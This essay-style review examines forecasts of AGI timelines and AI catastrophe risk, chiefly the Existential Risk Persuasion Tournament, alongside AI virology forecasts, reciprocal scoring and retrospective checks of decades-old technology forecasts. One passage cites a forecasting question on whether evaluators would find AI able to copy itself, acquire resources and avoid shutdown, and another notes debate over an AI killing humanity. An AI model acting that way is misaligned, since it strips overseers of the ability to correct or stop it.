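The arrival of AGI before 2028 would be much stronger evidence for the AI Futures Project's forecasts than its absence would be for LEAP's. A 50% chance of AGI before 2028 is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 2%. If AGI arrives by then, the evidence will favour the first forecast by 25 to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second by only about two to one. Even the two-to-one figure assumes that AI companies keep going at full speed, since a deliberate slowdown in 2027 would leave the AI Futures Project's forecast untested.

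## Risk estimates for 2030 and for 2100

Forecasts of AI disasters are even harder to check than forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because nobody can know whether they were right until a disaster happens or most of a century passes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same people estimated the risk from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered many questions about the next two or three years, so researchers can compare their short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100.

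### The tournament and its forecasts

The XPT ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants, a little over half of them superforecasters. The others were experts on dangers to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics, and only about 30 of them specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone debated the questions again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

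Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. For later years, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

The median forecasts below come from Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

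| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' extinction forecast was 200 times as high as the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times as high for 2100. The gap in percentage points nevertheless grew from about 0.02 to 2.6, so whether the two groups disagree more about the near or the distant future depends on the measure.

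Four months of debate hardly moved either group. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for support for their existing beliefs when nobody can soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same pattern could appear without any bias, because everyone forecasting next year's benchmark scores starts from the same recent scores, while a forecast for 2100 depends on assumptions that hardly any data constrain.

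### How the yearly risk changes

If the risk of extinction were the same every year from the end of the tournament to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean an annual risk of about 0.005%, and the experts' 3% would mean about 0.04%. Roughly eight of those 78 years fall before the end of 2030, so the risk by then would be about 0.04% for the superforecasters and 0.3% for the experts. The superforecasters' actual forecast for 2030 was nearly 400 times lower than this, and the experts' was about 16 times lower.

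The annual hazards for each period show when the participants expected the danger to come:

| Event and group | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

People who think AI can't threaten humanity until it becomes far more capable have reason to expect the yearly risk to rise. A later fall in the yearly risk suggests that the first decades with very capable AI are the most dangerous, perhaps because people who survive them will have learned to control it. In the experts' forecasts, the yearly risk rises and then falls, and is highest between 2031 and 2050.

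The superforecasters' extinction hazard keeps rising after 2050, although their catastrophe hazard falls slightly. They may have thought that only a later, more advanced AI could kill everyone. Teams that doubted extinction often argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Other teams replied that an AI would need to succeed only once, and might improve itself until it found a way.

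The exact size of the 2030 forecasts means little. The superforecasters' median for extinction is one in a million, a round number that some people may use to mean "practically impossible". Some forecasts were also very different from the median. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2030. Even if everyone else had answered zero, that forecast would put the average of the 88 forecasts at about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the actual median.

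Other surveys find much higher risks for 2030 because they count smaller disasters. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk and on average gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, whereas the XPT required about 800 million deaths. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a cyberattack could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone.

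After the tournament, many participants also estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the later question covered human extinction from any cause, while the earlier figures covered only extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters had already put the risk from all causes by 2100 at 1%. Comparing the later forecasts for 2100 and 2200 is fairer, since only the deadline changed. The superforecasters' forecast rose from 1% to 3%, and the experts' from 6% to 7%. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters expected much of the risk to come after 2100.

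### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The AI questions covered three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

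| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that in 2022 the median superforecaster expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030. These were medium- or long-range forecasts at the time, and both were years too late.

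If the four questions were independent, these outcomes would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But better language models led to all four results. If the results count as a single surprise, the averages in the table favour the experts by only about 2.5 to one.

Unlike the AI forecasts, the forecasts of climate technology were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI results alone therefore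 don't show that experts forecast technology better.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

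### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given low risks for 2100, for example, that would have been some reason to take low estimates more seriously. But the institute found that accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about each of the risks it examined, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

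With 169 people, chance alone will usually produce a correlation somewhere between −0.15 and 0.15, so a real link has to be larger than that to stand out. The measured correlation will also be weaker than the true one, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores on any two questions. The reliability *R* of a score based on *k* questions, meaning the share of the differences between people that reflects skill, is:

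R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of *R*. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3. With 38 separate questions, *R* is 0.67 and the expected measurement is about 0.24, which the study would probably have detected. But many of the questions overlapped, as the AI benchmarks did. If the 38 questions contained only as much information as ten separate ones, *R* would fall to 0.34 and the expected measurement to about 0.18. The study would then have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the link. (The value of ρ is an assumption for illustration.)

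The tournament could therefore have detected a strong link but might well have missed a modest one. Among the AI experts alone, it could have missed even a fairly strong link, because chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.36 in either direction in a group of 30.

Opposite effects may also have cancelled out in the overall accuracy score. People who expect little to change score well when unlikely events don't happen, and they probably give low estimates of risk for 2100. But the AI questions favored people who expect rapid change, who probably give high estimates. Comparing beliefs about AI risk with accuracy on AI questions alone would be more useful, but four closely related outcomes are too few for that. In the AI Digest survey, which asked about more AI outcomes, people who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than the others.

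More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one. Other questions cover the shares of people in rich countries who are in work or looking for it, and of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These are closer to AI's effects on society than benchmark scores are. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over two years still do so over eight, which matters to anyone hoping to use their forecasts for 2100.

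### Skeptics and concerned forecasters

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments for AI risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people very concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and summarised each other's views in video calls.

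The skeptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the new public and political attention to AI after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments.

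They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow, and how quickly:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
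| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups nearly agree on the risk of severe harm over 1,000 years, which includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group put this risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%, so much of the dispute seems to be about timing. The concerned group gave a 32% chance of mass death by 2100, four-fifths of its figure for severe harm over the whole millennium. The skeptics gave 1%, one-thirtieth of theirs. If the skeptics' 30% risk were spread over the millennium at a constant yearly rate, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, so they expected the rest of this century to be somewhat safer than the average later century.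 The concerned group expected it to be by far the most dangerous.

This also means the skeptics didn't think AI was safe. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of severe harm within 1,000 years has reason to support work on AI safety, though perhaps not an emergency halt to AI development.

However, the agreement over 1,000 years may be weaker than it looks. The longer question covered more kinds of harm as well as more time, so someone could answer 30% mainly because they fear widespread misery. People may also choose middling numbers when they have almost no evidence, so forecasts of 30% and 40% may reflect a shared lack of knowledge more than a shared view of AI.

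Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect on a typical pair, one concerned and one skeptical, who began 22.7 percentage points apart. If an evaluator found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the skeptic barely more so. If no evaluator did, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Averaged over both outcomes by their probability, the gap would shrink by only about one point.

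Progress in AI capabilities seemed to matter even less. The participants' answers implied that learning whether AI had solved new mathematics problems would, on average, move a typical pair's forecasts slightly further apart. Their answers therefore suggest that the AI-assisted solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 should do little to settle their dispute about risk. The two groups were looking for different evidence. A widely accepted theoretical solution to the problem of making AI safe would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% and left the skeptics' forecasts unchanged. The skeptics wanted to see AI do real harm or seek power before they worried more.

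According to a Forecasting Research Institute summary of the project, nobody should expect one question to remove most of such a large disagreement, because if such a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already. That seems right for questions whose answers both sides can roughly foresee. Several outcomes together might remove more of the disagreement, but the project didn't cover combinations.

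### Forecasts about AI and virology

Some forecasts of risk depend on when AI will gain a particular ability, and forecasters can misjudge the timing even when the ability is close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems with laboratory experiments.

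Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by the test's developers, says that AI had begun to surpass experts about a year earlier. Matching a top team is harder than beating a typical expert, but many participants had probably misjudged both what AI could do when they answered and how fast it would improve.

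By the earlier group's reasoning, forecasters should then have raised their estimate of the risk for 2028 to about 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that they didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the same year, after o3 had passed the threshold. Their median was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups contained different people, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. But the result is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be five times as high", because once AI can do it, people may decide that the test meant less than they had thought.

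Parry and colleagues focused mainly on a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

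In the same field, then, AI did well on a test sooner than forecasters expected but helped beginners at a laboratory bench less than they expected. The superforecasters came closest on the laboratory result, expecting 16% of the AI group to succeed, and the virologists were furthest away at 40%. After learning the results, participants lowered their median risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 most accurate forecasters had started at 0.18%, which is a tiny difference compared with the range of opinion, since a quarter of all participants had said 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy was little help in choosing between people's views of the larger risk.

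### Rewarding forecasts nobody can score yet

Tournaments improve forecasts partly by paying for accuracy, which is impossible when the answer is decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore consider ordinary tournaments poorly suited to the subject. Reciprocal scoring is meant to replace the missing reward. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly should do the same, because their own best estimate is then also their best guess at that median.

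*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method's main weakness with three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research regardless, the others can win only by doing it too. The method therefore needs forecasters whom the others trust to make an effort.

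To test reciprocal scoring, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups in June 2021. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The accuracy group could win a prize for being close to the actual outcome, and the reciprocal scoring group for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. On a measure that scored participants' full ranges instead of their central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for accuracy.

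This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but it covers forecasts less than a month ahead. Anyone could look up recent case numbers and oil prices, so trying harder made forecasts more accurate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues' mathematical model likewise assumes that each person's information is correct on average. If everyone's information about AI is instead wrong by the same amount *b*, and the true value is θ, the group's median will settle near θ + *b*. The largest prizes will go to the people who predict θ + *b*, so motivating forecasters more would only make them agree more closely on the wrong answer.

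The method can also reward forecasters for ignoring private evidence about an AI system, unless the other group is likely to find it too. Large teams reduce this problem if their members share information well. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is about a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Friends in opposite groups could also coordinate their answers, so organisers have to keep the groups anonymous or compare each forecaster with several groups.

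In the XPT, participants gave their own long-range forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. In both groups, the fifth who predicted others' answers most accurately expected less danger from AI. The 16 superforecasters in this top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, who put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

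Hadshar suggests that these forecasts may deserve more weight if people with good reciprocal scores also tend to forecast accurately, and mentions some evidence that they do in the short run. But the XPT found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about AI risk, which weakens the case for trusting the lower figures. Superforecasters also did better than experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

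A more basic problem is that people often assume others think as they do, so someone whose own forecast is close to the median will predict the median well without knowing more about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much risk other people would see, which would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about the danger. The 2030 outcomes should at least show whether the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts in 2022 also made the best eight-year forecasts.

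## Past technology forecasts checked ten to fifty years later

The XPT's forecasts for 2030 are still open, but many older forecasts looked much further ahead, and their target dates passed long ago. Researchers have checked forecasts from books and reports published since the 1960s. The success rates they found range from 14% to 89%, partly because they scored the forecasts in very different ways.

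### What the studies found

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored 310 forecasts that gave a date for a technological event in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years in either direction. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of the longer ones. An extension of the project to 1,055 forecasts also found the short-range ones more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

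*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found no such decline. Mullins, who had also worked on the first project, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 reports dated 1964 to 2000 and covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20.

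In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel of experts later judged that fewer than half had come true in time (Albright 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*). About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication had come true, but fewer than half had in every other field.

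Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020. The forecasts came from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

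The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein also made many non-fiction predictions. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score these predictions. He explains in the newsletter Cold Takes that the three weren't famous merely for having been right. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

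| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, from the 310 | Up to 10 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Technology, from the 310 | 11 or more | Same rule | 14% |
| Various subjects, 435 forecasts | 10 or more | Same rule | 35% |
| Innovations listed in 1967 | 33 | Panel's average rating at least "okay" | About 45% |
| Military technology for 2020 | About 20–30 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |

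The gap between 14% and 35% is the most puzzling, because both figures are based on the same rule. The wider range of subjects doesn't explain it, since 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded too. The choice of documents may matter more. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while in Mullins's sample these were the largest group. Success also varied greatly between documents. Among the larger sets Mullins checked, 68% of the forecasts in a NASA report on space succeeded, compared with 16% of those in a 1964 study by RAND. Adding or removing a few such reports could change the overall rate a lot.

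### One forecast, three verdicts

In 1978 a report forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual rate reached 55% in 1985 and 58.5% in 1990.

Mullins treated this as a forecast of when employment would reach 55.2%. It was a 12-year forecast, so the 30% rule allowed an error of 3.6 years either way, and any date from about mid-1986 to mid-1993 would have counted as correct. Employment reached that level in 1985, so the forecast failed.

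Comparing the two percentages instead gives an error of 3.3 points, or about 6% of the true value, so the forecast succeeds if the tolerance is 10%. It also succeeds under a version of Kott and Perconti's rule, which counts a forecast as correct if the event happens by the target date, however early.

The 30% rule also allows larger errors for longer forecasts, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year one. If the report had made the same forecast in 1973, 17 years ahead, the allowed error would have been 5.1 years, and arriving five years early would have counted as a success. Mullins's level success rate therefore suggests that errors measured in years grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast, not that distance made no difference.

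Kott and Perconti's one-sided deadline helps explain their much higher score. If someone predicted in 1996 that the army would have a certain weapon by 2020, and engineers finished it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give full credit, but under the 30% rule the weapon would have arrived about eight years too early to count. They also gave full credit for a system that had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army had bought it. This is reasonable for forecasts of what technology can do, but those are easier to get right than forecasts of what armies will use.

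Albright's panel used a stricter rule. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight people rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant that a good prediction had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. If seven people gave a 2 and one gave a 3, the average would be 2.125, and the forecast would not count as accurate even though seven of the eight raters thought it had come true.

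### Vague wording, missing caveats and generous judges

RAND's 1964 study included a forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do little else, so whether the forecast came true depends on whether skill at chess is enough to count. Mullins's team rejected only eight of 769 forecasts as unusable, mostly for vagueness, but about 41% of those they checked needed moderate or heavy interpretation. Some made no sense if read literally, such as the RAND study's prediction that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, when the bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942.

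Vagueness may also explain some of the success of computing forecasts. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was "pervasive business use of computers", which would have been hard to get wrong once computers became cheap. One of the worst was human hibernation lasting months or years, which is much more specific. But wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference between fields, since many of Kott and Perconti's items described particular military systems, and the forecasts about information technologies still did better.

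Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning statements of the form "if research goes well, this technology may be available by 2020" into plain predictions that it would be. This makes the forecasts easier to score, but it hides whether the forecasters were overconfident. A success rate of 76% would suggest overconfidence if they had been 95% sure, but underconfidence if they had thought the chances were about even.

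Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If so, they were extremely overconfident, since only 45% did. They may instead have meant only that each item had a good chance of coming true, which would make their error smaller.

Selection can make old forecasts look more accurate than they were. In 2014 journalists praised Asimov's forecasts from 1964, but they would have had little reason to revive a forgotten essay that got everything wrong. Mullins's documents avoid much of this problem because Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned the study, chose them for their seriousness rather than their accuracy. However, Mullins left more than 300 of the 761 usable forecasts unresolved. The true success rate would be 20% if all of those failed and 63%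 if they all succeeded.

Judges also have some freedom in scoring forecasts. Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". The first part was correct. Whether the second was correct depends on whether the judge accepts NASA's long-term plans as proof or requires a spacecraft under construction.

In the Army study, scientists' scores for one forecast, a robotic ground vehicle that could scout ahead, ranged from 0.3 to 1. Kott and Perconti settled such disagreements by choosing the prevailing view and giving extra weight to the scientists they considered most knowledgeable. They published their results two years before the forecasts' deadline, though this could only have lowered the scores of technologies that were nearly ready.

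Their highest figure, 89%, is the share of forecasts that pointed to areas where research had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. This is a very lenient test, since a forecast of fusion power would have passed it for most of the past 50 years. Armies also help decide which military research gets funded, so the forecasters may have influenced the result they were predicting.

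### Can old forecasts teach anyone much?

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, concluded in the organization's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that past forecasting exercises reveal little about how well long-range forecasting works. He argued that many forecasts are too vague to judge, and even precise ones may concern figures that nobody recorded. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, had little reason to aim for accuracy, and left no simple baseline to compare with their results. When one method did better than another, usually no one can say why. Old forecasts may also differ too much from the ones people want to make today.

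Mullins's comparison of methods supports his point about causes. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts from expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so their poor record may reflect that study's subjects or wording. Without the NASA report's 28 forecasts, the success rate for trend forecasts also falls to about 37%, almost the same as the 38% for forecasts from computer models.

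Muehlhauser was also unimpressed by the finding that every method did better than random guessing. Mullins calculated the odds of a lucky guess as if each forecast gave a date for an event. But some forecasts, such as the one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, don't predict an event.

A few old forecasting exercises can be compared fairly with chance. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care in which forecasters expected nine developments to occur within 30 years and nine others not to. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, at least on this narrow subject.

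Muehlhauser's objections apply most strongly to the overall success rates of 14%, 45% and 76%. These can't show whether forecasters got better or worse between the 1960s and the 1990s, because each depends on its own rules and documents. Comparisons within one study are more useful, since the same judges apply the same rule to every forecast. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better than most others. They used three different scoring methods, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, although none of the studies could establish the reason for it.

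### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the superforecaster research, collected long-range forecasts that avoid several of these problems. Open Philanthropy points out that accuracy declined only slightly over longer horizons in his earlier work, which people often cite as evidence that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 for forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead.

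In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead after the last of them came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders change. Forecasters counted as specialists if they had worked professionally on the subject or, for the 1997 group, had written about it. There were 15 specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

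The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is the score for giving every case the same probability, set to the rate at which the event actually happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Actual frequency for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
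| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

All the forecasters' scores get worse with distance, partly because more had changed by then. Only 2% of the nuclear cases changed within five years, compared with 12% within 25, and forecasters can score well on rare events by predicting no change. Comparing each score with the benchmark in the last column shows skill better. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third of the benchmark's at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the benchmark shrank from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25, and the specialists did no better than anyone else.

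In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also measured how well people ranked the cases by how likely they were to change. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that changed than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, scores fell from 86% to 75%.

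The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps more in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons than in forecasting border changes because the causes are more regular. To build a bomb, a country needs known equipment and materials, a reason to want one, and a way to withstand foreign pressure. A specialist can look for these conditions years in advance. Borders change for many local reasons, so knowing one case well may not help much with the next. Expertise also adds nothing when the causes are obvious to everyone.

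The specialists' success depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers. The specialists' 25-year forecasts for these countries averaged 71–75%, compared with 51–54% for the generalists. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had built a bomb, but an arms race across the Middle East would have reduced it.

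Forecasters also worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought the chance was 2% had to answer zero. About 65% of all answers were zero.

Many forecasters also gave near and distant forecasts that were inconsistent with each other. If a country has a 20% chance of getting nuclear weapons within five years and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave 10- and 25-year forecasts lower than a constant yearly risk would produce. They may have had reasons to expect the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people start from their first number and adjust it too little.

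Forecasts of nuclear war show how the time horizon can affect disagreements. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave on average a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other participants gave 13%. Over 100 years, the averages were 40% and 42%. The specialists' forecasts work out at about 0.5% a year for both periods, but the other participants' fall from 1.4% a year over the first decade to 0.5% over the century. As in the XPT, the two groups disagreed most, proportionally, about the nearest date. The 100-year forecasts run until 2097, so we don't yet know which group is right about the century.

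These results answer some of Muehlhauser's objections, because the forecasters stated probabilities, the questions were precise and there was a baseline. The online version of his article has linked to the results since March 2023. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that forecasters had a good chance of predicting successfully, so the results don't show that people can forecast most things 25 years ahead.

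### Is AI a slow-moving variable?

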